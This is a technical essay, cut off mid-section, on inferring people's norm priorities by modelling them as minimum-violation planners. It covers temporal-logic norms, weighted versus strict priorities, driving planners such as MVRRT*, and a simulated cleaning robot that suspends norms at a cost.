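# Inferring norm priorities by modelling the demonstrator as a minimum-violation planner

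## Norms as temporal-logic rules and the problem of inferring their priorities

People live by many norms and cannot always keep all of them. When norms conflict, the one a person breaks is evidence of which they consider more important. A small line of research in robotics and artificial intelligence tries to estimate numerical priorities from this evidence. Its methods write each norm as a formula in a temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things unfold over time. They assume that the observed person, the demonstrator, plans so as to violate the norms as little as possible, and they search for the priorities under which the observed behaviour would be expected.

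When a vehicle breaks down ahead of a car on a two-lane road with a solid double white line down the middle, the driver can either cross the line or stay put and make no progress. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives a related case from Singapore's driving handbooks. One has a rule to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another has a rule against crossing a solid double white line, so a driver who passes must break one of the rules unless the lane is unusually wide.

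A bystander who sees the driver cross the line to pass the obstruction can infer that the driver considered crossing less bad than waiting, but not by how much. This inference assumes that the driver saw the line, knew the rule and was not just following the car in front. Repeated observation helps estimate the difference. If the same driver waits out a ten-second delay but crosses when the wait looks like ten minutes, then the driver considers crossing worse than a ten-second delay but less bad than a ten-minute one.

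### Norms in LTL and STL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the light is green" that are true or false at each moment. Formulas combine them with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and four temporal operators. X p means p holds at the next step, G p means p holds now and at every later step, F p means p holds now or at some later step, and p U q means p holds until q does. A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of moments.

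| Norm in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never collide | G ¬collision |
| Keep to the lower limit in a slow zone | G (slowZone → belowLimit) |
| Reach the checkpoint | F checkpoint |
| Do not talk to someone who is speaking | G (¬talk U ¬speaking) |

The first three simplify driving examples from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues. The last simplifies a norm for a household robot from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. It requires the robot to keep quiet whenever the person is speaking, until they stop. "Until" also requires that the person eventually stop, so if they kept speaking forever, the robot would violate the norm whatever it did. Someone teaching a child this norm wouldn't intend that, which shows how translating a norm into logic can add or lose meaning.

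Whether a norm is true or false does not measure how badly it was violated. G ¬crossLine is false both for a driver who crosses the line for one second and for a driver who spends the day on the wrong side. Planners for conflicting norms therefore assign each norm a violation cost, often the number of time steps that one would have to remove from the record for the norm to hold.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to continuous quantities such as speed and distance, and adds time bounds. The robustness of an STL formula is the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates it. For the rule "stay at or below 50 km/h for the next ten seconds", robustness is 50 minus the highest speed in that window. A car that peaks at 47 scores 3, and one that peaks at 56 scores −6. "Always" takes the lowest score over the window and "eventually" takes the highest, so robustness measures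 the size of a violation but not its duration.

### The world, the automaton and the conflict

Planning with such formulas requires a model of the world whose states are labelled with propositions. The simplest is a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transitions each action causes between states, and a labelling function that lists the propositions true in each state. For example, a traffic light can have a red state (no label) and a green state (label g). Its only possible history alternates between the two, and this history satisfies G F g, "green again and again". In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action instead gives a probability for each next state, and a policy gives a probability to each action. Most MDPs also include a reward function, which Kasenberg and Scheutz replace with the norms while keeping the labels.

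Whether an agent is keeping a norm can depend on what happened long ago, which the current state may not record. Algorithms can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that changes state with each new set of labels and so records whatever the formula needs about the past. For example, a care robot in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) must help a patient exactly while the patient's last signal was one of consent, so the automaton's state has to record which signal came last. Pairing the world state with the states of all the automata gives a product state, and the best action depends only on the current product state. However, ten norms with three automaton states each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of every world state, and Kasenberg and Scheutz report that their planner takes time and space exponential in the number of norms.

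A norm conflict is a situation in which no available behaviour satisfies every norm. Because outcomes in an MDP can be uncertain, Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict as a case where the probability of keeping all the norms is zero under every policy. This is narrower than ordinary usage, since even a one-in-a-million chance of keeping every norm means there is no conflict. In a conflict, a planner that maximises the probability of perfect compliance cannot choose between policies, because they all score zero. It ranks a driver who edges over the line equally with one who mounts the pavement. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, does not help either, because its basic principles imply that everything is obligatory when two obligations exclude each other.

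### Weights and strict priorities

People rank their norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that English has a scale for this, running from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and report from preliminary research that people largely agree on the order of such terms. The scale measures what a community demands, which may differ from the priorities a researcher infers for one driver from that driver's behaviour.

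Planners commonly represent such a ranking with either weights or strict priorities. With weights, the planner multiplies each norm's violation cost by a positive number and minimises the sum, so a large enough violation of a low-weight norm can outweigh a small violation of a high-weight one. With strict priorities, the planner compares behaviours on the highest norm first and uses the next only to break ties. Kasenberg and Scheutz sketch a mixture, with a strict order between classes of norms and weights within each class, though the planner they built uses only weights. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a strict order to STL rules.

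The two schemes can recommend different actions in the same spot. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated car meets parked vehicles, pedestrians and another moving car. One trajectory keeps every rule except minimum speed, on which it has a violation score of 0.646. Another leaves the lane a little and loses less time, scoring 0.124 on lane keeping and 0.111 on minimum speed. Lane keeping ranks higher. Under the strict order the first trajectory wins, because 0 beats 0.124 on the higher rule and the comparison stops there. Now give minimum speed a weight of 1 and lane keeping a weight of 3. The first trajectory costs 0.646 and the second 3 × 0.124 + 0.111 = 0.483, so the second wins, and it goes on winning until lane keeping weighs about 4.3 times as much as minimum speed. (Each rule has its own scoring formula, so a weight converts units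 as well as expressing importance.)

An observer who sees a human driver take the second trajectory will draw different conclusions depending on the scheme. Under strict priorities, the driver must rank progress above lane keeping, whereas under weights, the driver may care four times as much about the lane as about speed and still leave it. I see no way to settle this from one choice, but the engineering papers give some reason to doubt that people's priorities are strict. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car stops behind a parked vehicle and breaks only the minimum-speed rule, which is the best option under its priority order. The researchers then relax lane keeping as well, because stopping "might not be a desirable behavior".

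Designers usually set these priorities by hand. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the solid line above the dashed one, in line with common traffic law. The law gives that order but does not specify how many dashed-line crossings would be as bad as one solid-line crossing. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) ranks the rule against crossing a dotted line above the rule to travel in the correct direction. Its stated reason is to avoid frequent lane switching, which has more to do with smooth driving than with the importance of the rules.

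### From behaviour back to priorities

The forward problem is to find the behaviour that violates a set of norms least, given the world and the norms' priorities. If the priorities are weights w₁, …, w_N, this means finding the policy that minimises the expected value of w₁·Viol₁ + … + w_N·Viol_N, where Violᵢ is the violation cost for norm i. The inverse problem is to find the weights, given the world, the norms' formulas and some recorded behaviour. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, describes both problems and a third, which is to find the formulas themselves from behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, solve the inverse problem by adjusting the weights until a model policy resembles the observed one. Doubling every weight leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so they require the weights to sum to one.

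Inferring priorities from behaviour requires a generative model, an account of how priorities produce behaviour. Here the model has two parts. The first is the planner, which works out the expected violation cost of each option under a candidate set of weights. It treats drivers as if they computed these costs, though no driver does so at the wheel. Kasenberg and colleagues defend this kind of assumption with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that ascribing aims to an agent can help predict its behaviour even when it has no such aims. They gave some support for it by inferring norms from simulated agents that followed random rewards. In many of the 50 trials, the inferred norms led to nearly as much reward as the agents had earned. This is evidence about prediction, and it doesn't establish that a fitted weight matches anything the demonstrator cares about.

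The second part is a rule for errors. If the model gave the cheapest option probability one, a single slip would rule out the true weights altogether. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann policy, which gives option a the probability

P(a) = exp(−β·C(a)) / Σ exp(−β·C(a′)),

where C(a) is the option's cost, the sum runs over all available options, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the cheapest. Suppose there are two options, with costs 1 and 2. At β = 1 the demonstrator takes the cheaper one 73% of the time and the dearer one 27%. At β = 5 the split is 99.3% to 0.7%.

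β also decides how much each observation counts. Compare one set of weights that gives the options costs 1 and 2 with another that gives them 2 and 1. Seeing the demonstrator take the first option once favours the first set by a factor of e, about 2.7, at β = 1, and by e⁵, about 148, at β = 5. A researcher who assumes β = 5 for someone who really behaves like β = 1 will treat roughly one choice in four as a near-impossibility, and the fit will bend the weights to accommodate it. Estimating β from the same choices runs into another snag, because multiplying every weight by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by ten. And the rule covers only one kind of error, in which dear mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A driver who never noticed the line made no such mistake, yet the model can only treat the crossing as a choice.

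Behaviour that satisfies every norm is weak evidence about their priorities, because its cost is zero under any weights. The Boltzmann rule still draws an inference from it, but a suspect one. Suppose a driver on an empty road stays in lane when the only alternative is to drift over the line, at a violation cost of 1. With β = 5, that choice has probability 0.73 if the line's weight is 0.2 and 0.98 if it is 0.8, so the heavier weight fits slightly better. Since the weights sum to one, the other norms must then weigh less, although the driver never had to choose between them. Conflicts give much stronger evidence. If the driver must either cross or wait, each at a violation cost of 1, and crosses, then weights of 0.2 for the line and 0.8 for waiting fit about twenty times better than the reverse. Each conflict still gives only one comparison, at one ratio of violation costs, which is why Kasenberg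 and Scheutz expect more varied demonstrations to recover the weights more accurately.

### Why logic and not a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar without temporal-logic formulas, by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz object that reward functions based only on the current state and action cannot capture norms that depend on past events. They also object that reward functions are hard to interpret and can be hard to transfer to new environments.

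Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) support the first complaint with a proof in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. Their example has three states and two norms: after p, bring about q and then r; after s, bring about q and then avoid r. The only state where q holds lies between the other two, and the correct exit from it depends on which state the agent came from. A reward on states and actions always has an optimal policy that takes the same action each time it visits a state, and no such policy can satisfy both norms. Arnold and colleagues put its failure rate at half, but in their example it fails on every visit to the middle state after the first. Only a policy that chooses between the two exits with equal probability reduces the failure rate to half.

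The care robot simulation illustrates the same point. Kasenberg and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, in which the patient signalled only occasionally, and ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on them. In all 500 trials, the resulting robot took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps. Failure was almost certain because the state left out the one fact that mattered, the patient's last signal. The signal could be added to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows in advance which parts of the past will matter practically knows the norm already. They add that storing the entire past would not work because no state would ever recur. The automaton built from the formula stores only the part of the past that the norm needs.

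That reply also limits the first complaint to rewards defined on world states alone. Once the state also tracks the automaton, forming a product state, an LTL norm can be expressed as a reward. The agent receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight for each step it has to leave out, and ordinary planning methods apply. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves more generally that every problem with an objective from a class that includes LTL can be reduced to maximising long-run average reward, using finite memory and without changing which policies are optimal.

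The other two complaints hold up better. A weight on G ¬crossLine is attached to a rule that a driver could dispute, and it keeps its meaning on any road where one can tell whether a car has crossed a line. Kasenberg and Scheutz state this condition themselves, requiring that the new world share the old one's propositions. But somebody has to choose those propositions and write the formulas, and Arnold and Scheutz warn in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's spirit. A driver who crosses the solid line to let an ambulance through has kept to the spirit of the traffic rules, but if the list of norms has no entry for ambulances, inference can make the crossing look likely only by lowering the weight on the line.

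## Planning a car's route with the least rule-breaking

The idea that an agent breaks its rules as little as possible comes from robot control. In 2013 Jana Tůmová, Luis Reyes Castro, Gavin Hall, Pratik Chaudhari, Sertac Karaman, Emilio Frazzoli and Daniela Rus, most of them at MIT, published three planners between them for vehicles that cannot follow all their rules. Most planners of the time searched for a behaviour that satisfied a specification in temporal logic and reported failure if there was none. Given the rule "always stay in the right lane", such a planner returns no route for a car stuck behind a parked vehicle. A human driver would pull out, pass and pull back in, and the group wanted the car to do the same.

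The three planners were designed to control vehicles, and their papers make no claim about how people drive. An inverse method runs a planner's optimisation backwards, so it uses that planner's measure of violation, which differs among the three.

### A fixed reward for each formula

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) attaches a reward to each LTL formula. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward from the formulas it satisfies, which is equivalent to minimising the total reward of the formulas it breaks. The reward therefore acts as the norm's weight, and the violation cost is 1 for a broken norm and 0 for a kept one.

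To find the best plan, the group built a single automaton with rewards on its transitions, combined it with the model of the world and searched the result once. The more obvious method, looking for a plan that satisfies each subset of the formulas in turn, would take up to 1,024 searches for ten formulas. Because LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, the search returns a finite opening followed by a loop that the vehicle repeats forever.

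The same scheme can express strict priorities. Suppose four formulas, in order of importance, have rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Keeping the first and breaking the other three earns 8, while breaking the first and keeping the other three earns 7, so keeping the first is always better. Doubling the reward at each step up the list gives a strict order for any number of formulas. This works because a norm's violation cost can never exceed 1. If the cost could grow without limit, as a number of seconds can, no choice of weights would guarantee a strict order.

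The group tested the planner on a simulated rescue mission with three captured units, seven enemy targets, two aircraft and a ground vehicle. The reward was 10 for each unit brought back to base, 10 for following a required pick-up order, and 1 for each vehicle that survived and returned. Two of the units could not both be rescued. The best plan earned 32, which fits two rescues (20), the correct order (10) and two surviving vehicles (2). It crashed one aircraft into a target to free one of the units. An observer could infer that rescuing the unit mattered more than keeping the aircraft, but not that it mattered ten times as much, because a rescue reward of 2 would have justified the same sacrifice.

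A fixed reward also stops influencing the plan once the vehicle has broken the rule. A car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle immediately loses the whole reward for "always stay in the right lane" and gains nothing by going back. Under this model, a driver's return to the lane must come from some other norm or from chance.

### Deleting the moments that break a rule

In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) look for a motion that reaches the goal and violates only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state this planner's violation cost as the smallest number of states that one must delete for the rule to hold. Under the rule "always be in the right lane", a car whose successive positions are right, right, left, left, left, right has a violation cost of 3. One more state on the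 left would raise it to 4, so the planner favours returning to the right lane sooner.

For rules that depend on the past, the smallest deletion that satisfies the rule may not remove the part a person would call the violation. Suppose the rule is "after a no-overtaking sign, never overtake", and the record shows the car passing a sign and then overtaking for twenty states. Deleting those twenty states would satisfy the rule, but so would deleting the one state with the sign. The violation therefore counts as 1, however long the overtaking lasts.

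A count of states also depends on how finely the model divides up the road. If one model represents a stretch of wrong-lane driving with three states and another with thirty, the same manoeuvre gets ten times the penalty in the second model. The group's motion planner, MVRRT*, removes this dependence by weighting each deleted state in proportion to its duration. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* gives the full construction, and later methods for norm inference rely on similar techniques.

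The model of the road is a graph. Each state is a position and heading of the car, and each edge is a stretch the car can drive, with a duration. The labels (right lane, sidewalk and so on) may change at most once along an edge, so the car cannot drive onto the sidewalk and off again within a single edge, where the model would not record it.

A path through the graph produces a sequence of labels w. The operation vanish(w, I) erases the labels at the positions listed in I. For a rule with weight ϖ, the "level of unsafety" λ of a path is the cheapest erasure that leaves the rule satisfied:

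λ = min over I of Σ ϖ · Δᵢ, where i runs over I and vanish(w, I) satisfies the rule.

Here Δᵢ is the time the car takes to get from state i to the next one. Three seconds in the wrong lane at a weight of 2 therefore add a penalty of 6, whether the model divides those seconds into three states or thirty.

Trying every possible erasure would take far too long, so the group built the erasures into the automaton that checks the rule. An ordinary automaton reads the labels one by one and rejects the sequence if it breaks the rule. They added transitions that let the automaton read a forbidden label with a penalty equal to the rule's weight. Taking such a transition without changing state has the same effect as deleting the label. The modified automaton accepts every sequence, and the lowest total penalty among its runs on a sequence is that sequence's level of unsafety.

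The printed definition is looser than this because it allows penalized transitions between any two states of the automaton, so, read literally, it can penalize violations too little. Automata often include a dead-end state for sequences that have already broken the rule, and moving into it carries no penalty. A car could spend a minute in the wrong lane while the automaton stayed in the dead end, then incur the penalty for only one transition back. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, describe the added transitions as loops from a state to itself, which matches deletion. Anyone who inverts the planner needs that version too, since otherwise the model would treat long and short violations as nearly equal.

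When there are several rules, a single larger automaton tracks them all. The designer sorts the rules into priority classes, and each transition carries a list of penalties, one per class. Penalties add up within a class, but a higher-priority class always takes precedence over lower ones, so a path with total penalties (0, 1, 25) is preferred to one with (0, 2, 3).

The planner then forms the product of the road graph and this automaton, multiplies each transition's costs by the duration of the edge, and looks for the path from the start to the goal with the lowest total cost. Because a car has infinitely many possible positions, the planner builds the graph gradually. It picks a position at random, finds nearby states from which the car can drive there, and records the one that gives the lowest violation cost, using travel time to break ties. Then it checks whether going through the new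 state would lower the cost of reaching any of its neighbours. The group sketch a proof that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, the route converges to the best one with probability one.

Two features of the problem limit which drivers the model can describe. Reaching the goal is compulsory, so the planner never weighs arriving against breaking a rule. Travel time only breaks ties, so the planner takes any detour, however long, to avoid one second of violation. The driver from the previous section waits out a ten-second delay but crosses the line when the delay looks like ten minutes. The planner always waits if waiting will eventually get the car to its goal without a violation. To describe that driver, a modeller has to add a norm against delay and put it in the same class as the rule about the line.

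The comparison also leaves out collisions, because the planner never adds a stretch of road that passes through an obstacle. The weight the demonstrator puts on avoiding a crash therefore cannot be inferred from any observed route.

### Simulations and a golf cart

The simulated car drove at constant speed with a limited turning circle. The rule in the top priority class was against driving on the sidewalk, and the rule in the next was against crossing a solid centre line. The lowest class covered two rules, with a penalty of 1 per unit of time for travelling in the wrong direction and 10 for each crossing of a dotted line. The group penalised each line crossing once, regardless of its duration, which is an exception to their general definition.

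With no rules at all, the planner found a route that took 88.3 units of time and used the sidewalk. With the sidewalk and direction rules, the route took 122.3. The car passed one obstacle, returned to the right lane and then crossed over again to pass a second, with a penalty of 46.4 for travelling in the wrong direction. When the group added the penalty for dotted lines, the car stayed on the wrong side between the obstacles. The new route's total penalty was 84.1, and the old one's would have been 87.4.

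These figures are consistent with four crossings on the old route and two on the new one, which means that the new route keeps the car on the wrong side for about 17 more units of time but avoids two crossings. The planner would prefer it only if one crossing counts for more than eight or nine units of wrong-way driving. An observer who knew the rules and the road could therefore infer that the weight on crossings was above eight or nine. The true weight was 10, but this route alone would not let the observer tell 10 from 12.

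The planner improves its route for as long as it runs, so the route depends partly on how long the planner had. In one scenario with no solid lines, the route after 60 seconds of computation had a violation cost of 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds the planner had found a much longer route, of length 215.8, with a violation cost of only 1.6. An observer who assumed the first route was optimal would conclude that the driver traded wrong-way driving against travel time, which the planner never does. In another scenario, the route after 15 seconds crossed the solid line twice, at costs of (0, 2, 48.1), and the route after about 300 seconds crossed it once, at (0, 1, 25.17). The early route is worse in both classes, so no setting of the priorities makes it optimal, and the observer would have to treat it as a mistake. A human driver deciding in a second or two has even less time to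 search than the planner had in these runs.

The group also ran MVRRT* on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart carried two laser range-finders, used pre-made maps of the campus lanes, and followed the sidewalk, direction and dotted-line rules at about 10 km/h. In one run it moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, although the road curved there and the quickest route without the rules would have cut through the oncoming lane. The test shows that the planner can run fast enough to steer a slow vehicle. The group published no comparison with human drivers on the same roads, so the test is not evidence about whether people plan this way.

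Esterle and colleagues add that the method checks for collisions only with static obstacles and has no straightforward way to include the predicted movements of other vehicles. If a driver waits behind a parked van because a lorry is approaching, a model that omits the lorry would make the driver appear to care a great deal about staying in lane.

### The same route under different measures

Suppose a van is parked at the side of a narrow road and a driver can pass it by two routes. The wide route keeps well clear of the van but puts the car fully in the oncoming lane for 12 seconds, which breaks the lane rule. The tight route stays in lane but passes within a metre of the van for 3 seconds, which breaks the clearance rule. Both rules are in the same class, with a weight of 1 for the lane rule and 2 for the clearance rule. For the count of deleted states, suppose the road model represents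 the wide route's violation with three states of 4 seconds each and the tight route's with three states of 1 second each.

| Violation measure | Cost of wide route | Cost of tight route | Cheaper route | What taking the tight route implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken or not | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | Wide | Clearance weighs less than lane |
| States deleted | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Wide | Clearance weighs less than lane |
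| Seconds deleted | 12 × 1 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Tight | Clearance weighs less than four times lane |

The driver has the same priorities in every row, but the best route changes with the measure. The last column covers the reverse problem of inferring priorities from the route. Suppose the driver minimises weighted seconds and so takes the tight route. An observer who assumes the same measure will correctly conclude that clearance weighs less than four times as much as lane keeping. An observer who only asks which rules the driver broke will conclude that lane keeping matters more than clearance, which is the reverse of the true order. More observations of the same van would make this observer more confident in the wrong answer. Inferring priorities therefore requires choosing a violation measure first, because the inferred weights mean nothing without one.

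The measure matters less under a strict order. If clearance belongs to a higher class than lane keeping, the wide route is best in all three rows because it doesn't break the clearance rule. The measure still matters when every available route breaks the higher rule.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a later measure that adds the time a car spends in unsafe states to the number of unsafe transitions it makes, such as crossings of a line. It applies only to rules that can be checked by looking at two consecutive states, but the planner needs no automaton, so planning takes no longer than an ordinary shortest-route search. However, the sum depends on the unit of time. One crossing counts as much as a second in the wrong lane if time is in seconds, but as much as a whole minute if time is in minutes. Changing the unit would therefore change the weights that an observer infers.

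Esterle and colleagues object that loops that carry a penalty cannot distinguish violations that deserve a single penalty from those whose penalty should keep growing. They add a fixed penalty for each violation and then reset the automaton to its starting state, so a driver who overtakes on the wrong side three times receives three penalties. They acknowledge that the result still depends on the length of the time step.

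Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn against using STL robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies a rule, to compare plans under several rules. A planner that maximises robustness can score better by breaking one rule to satisfy another by a large margin. Their example is a car that leaves the road to get as far as possible from other vehicles. Counting only the margin by which a plan breaks a rule would remove this incentive, because extra distance would not improve the score. Kasenberg and Scheutz kept the idea of deletion when they moved to worlds with uncertain outcomes, and made later violations count for less than earlier ones.

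Observed behaviour can help to choose between measures of rule-breaking if the situations vary enough. In the van example, a researcher could shorten only the stretch of oncoming lane that the wide route uses. A driver who minimises weighted seconds will switch from the tight route to the wide one once the wide route needs less than 6 seconds in the oncoming lane, while a driver who cares only about which rules they break will take the wide route at every length. If every recorded van requires the same 12 seconds there, the data cannot distinguish a driver who minimises seconds from one who counts broken rules using different weights.

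## A cleaning robot that suspends norms at a cost

In the 2013 planners, a car that steers left always goes left. Homes are less predictable, because people move about and make messes. Kasenberg and Scheutz designed the planner in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* for settings like these, where an action can have several possible results. Their inverse method assumes the demonstrator plans in the same way.

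Kasenberg and Scheutz simulate a vacuum cleaner that looks after two rooms. A human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each time step and, in three of the four scenarios, leaves a new mess with probability 0.2 per step. An ordinary mess takes two steps to vacuum. Each of those steps uses two units of battery, and the robot regains three units for each step it waits at its docking station. If its battery or health runs out, it can never act again. The robot has up to four norms, with weights that they chose by hand.

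| Norm | Formula (simplified) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to a human who is speaking | G (¬talk U ¬speaking) | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or let them come to harm | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

These norms always conflict, because the human will eventually make a mess, which breaks the norm "always clean". A planner that maximises the probability of perfect compliance therefore cannot rank the robot's policies. It joins all the norms into one formula, which no policy can satisfy, so a robot that lets the human walk into broken glass scores no worse than one that prevents it.

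### Keeping or suspending each norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend norms for a penalty. At each time step, it chooses a physical action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton updates its state from the current labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. This extends the 2013 idea of deleting time steps to uncertain outcomes and infinite futures.

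The violation cost of a history τ for one norm is the cheapest set of deletions J that leaves the norm satisfied:

Viol(τ) = min over J of Σ γᵗ, where t runs over the steps in J and τ without those steps satisfies the norm.

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in all the experiments. If the rooms are dirty at steps 0, 1 and 2, the cleaning norm has a violation cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Discounting keeps the weighted total finite even if the robot breaks a norm at every step forever. That norm's violation cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it adds 100 times its weight to the total.

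The robot could try to avoid the cost of a dirty room by choosing "keep" while the room is dirty. The automaton would then enter a state from which the norm can never be satisfied. The planner gives all such states the highest possible cost, Σ wᵢ/(1 − γ), which is the cost of suspending every norm forever and comes to 4,020,600 with all four norms. Accepting a cost of 1 for a dirty room is therefore always better.

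To plan ahead, the robot needs the expected cost of each action in each product state (s, q), where q lists the automaton states q₁, …, q_N. Kasenberg and Scheutz write this out in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, with ãᵢ = 1 if the robot suspends norm i and 0 if it keeps it:

V(s, q, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over ã of [ Σ wᵢãᵢ + γ · min over a′ of V(s′, q′, a′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q′ᵢ is qᵢ if the robot suspends norm i and the automaton's normal next state otherwise. In words, the robot acts, sees what happened, decides which norms to suspend, pays for them, and then continues as cheaply as it can. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the cost of a state in terms of the costs of the states that follow it. Value iteration solves it by starting from a guess for every state and recomputing the right-hand side until the numbers stop changing.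 The robot does this once, before it moves, and afterwards takes the cheapest action in whatever product state it is in.

The 2018 definition differs only in that the robot decides whether to keep or suspend a norm when it chooses its physical action, before it knows the result. Taken literally, that would make cleaning pointless, because a new mess can appear at any step and the robot would always suspend the cleaning norm beforehand, whether or not it had vacuumed. The behaviour that Kasenberg and Scheutz report, and the costs they calculate, fit the later version, in which the robot chooses after seeing the new state.

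Some norms require an event to happen again and again. For these, the planner first looks for groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever while meeting the requirement. It then works out how to behave inside each group, and then how to reach one, with the least violation. The behaviour with the least violation inside a group may skip the state that the norm requires. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the robot occasionally take a random permitted action to prevent this, but in every domain they tried it was enough to discard the actions that led to more violation and search for such groups again.

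Suspending a norm removes time steps from the record but can't add any, so if the robot never does p, no suspension will satisfy the norm "eventually do p". The planner then assigns the maximal cost whatever else the robot does. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot shopping for glasses and a watch with enough money for only one of them, though it could also leave without paying. Suppose its norms are "eventually leave with the glasses", "eventually leave with the watch" and "never leave with anything unpaid". The 2018 planner would make it steal, whatever the weights. Theft takes one suspended step, while going without the watch has the maximal cost, which is at least 100 times as high at γ = 0.99.

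The 2019 planner avoids this result because it counts the objects for which a rule fails and gives the rule against theft a higher priority. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves the watch. Under the 2018 planner, a person who did the same would appear to have chosen the worst available outcome.

### Going back over past suspensions

The robot also revises its earlier choices. After each step, it works out every product state that some pattern of past suspensions could have led to, with the lowest cost C of getting there. It then takes itself to be in the state with the lowest value of

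C(state) + γᵗ⁺¹ · V*(state),

where V* is the expected cost of the best plan from that state, and it ignores states from which the norms are beyond rescue. The robot only has to update a table of costs, so the work per step does not grow with the length of the history.

A later event can change which past step has the lowest deletion cost. For example, the care robot from the first section must help the patient if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. Suppose the patient withdraws consent at step 5 and the robot, through some fault, goes on helping at steps 6 and 7. After step 6, the lowest-cost deletion is step 6 itself, at 0.941, against 0.951 for the withdrawal. After step 7, it is the withdrawal, still at 0.951, because deleting both steps of unwanted help would cost 1.87.

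The robot would therefore revise its record so that the withdrawal no longer counts. This returns its automaton to the "consent" state, in which the norm requires it to help, so it would go on helping until the next signal. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss such a case, but it follows from their formula. Most people would say that the second step of unwanted help made things worse, and would not take it as a reason to disregard the patient's objection.

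### Messes, a puddle, broken glass and a phone call

When the robot has only the cleaning norm, it vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks, even if a room is dirty. To dock, it has to suspend the norm for only a few steps, whereas running out of power would mean suspending it forever, at a cost of up to 100.

In the second scenario, the robot's room has a puddle that would damage the robot if vacuumed but evaporates by itself in three steps. Waiting has a cost of 2.9701 and vacuuming has a cost of at least 200, so the robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes to clean it up. An observer could infer from the wait that a step of damage matters more than a step of dirt, but not by how much, since waiting would still be best if damage had a weight of 3.

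Broken glass doesn't evaporate, and it injures the human each time they walk in. It also damages the robot if the robot vacuums it. In this scenario the robot can't warn the human. Vacuuming the glass costs 200. Leaving it for one step costs 1 for the dirt plus 0.125 × 40,000 for the risk of injury, or 5,001, so the robot vacuums it immediately.

Leaving the glass there for good would be far worse. At the published probabilities, the human would walk into it often enough to cause about 6.5 injuries after discounting, which at a weight of 40,000 each comes to roughly 260,000. But vacuuming at once is the best plan for any injury weight above about 31 (200 divided by 6.5), so an observer who sees the robot vacuum could not tell whether the weight is 40 or 40,000.

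In the last scenario the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone in the other room and stays there during the call. The robot needs one step to get there, and with probability 0.8 the call is still going on when it arrives. Warning the human and then leaving the glass forever has a total cost of 103.96, which is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the interruption plus 100 for the permanent dirt. This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

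The published figure leaves out the chance that the human hangs up and walks into the glass before the robot arrives. If both could happen within that one step, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 and the expected cost would be 1,000, so vacuuming would have been better.

Kasenberg writes that the results in every simulated domain matched the group's intuition about the right behaviour. The group applied no other standard, and it had also chosen the weights and the scenarios. The simulations show that the planner does what its designers wanted with four norms and two rooms, but they are not evidence that a person with the same priorities would do the same.

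### What the planner attributes to a demonstrator

Modelling an observed person with this planner applies its assumptions to that person, and any false assumption introduces error into the inferred weights.

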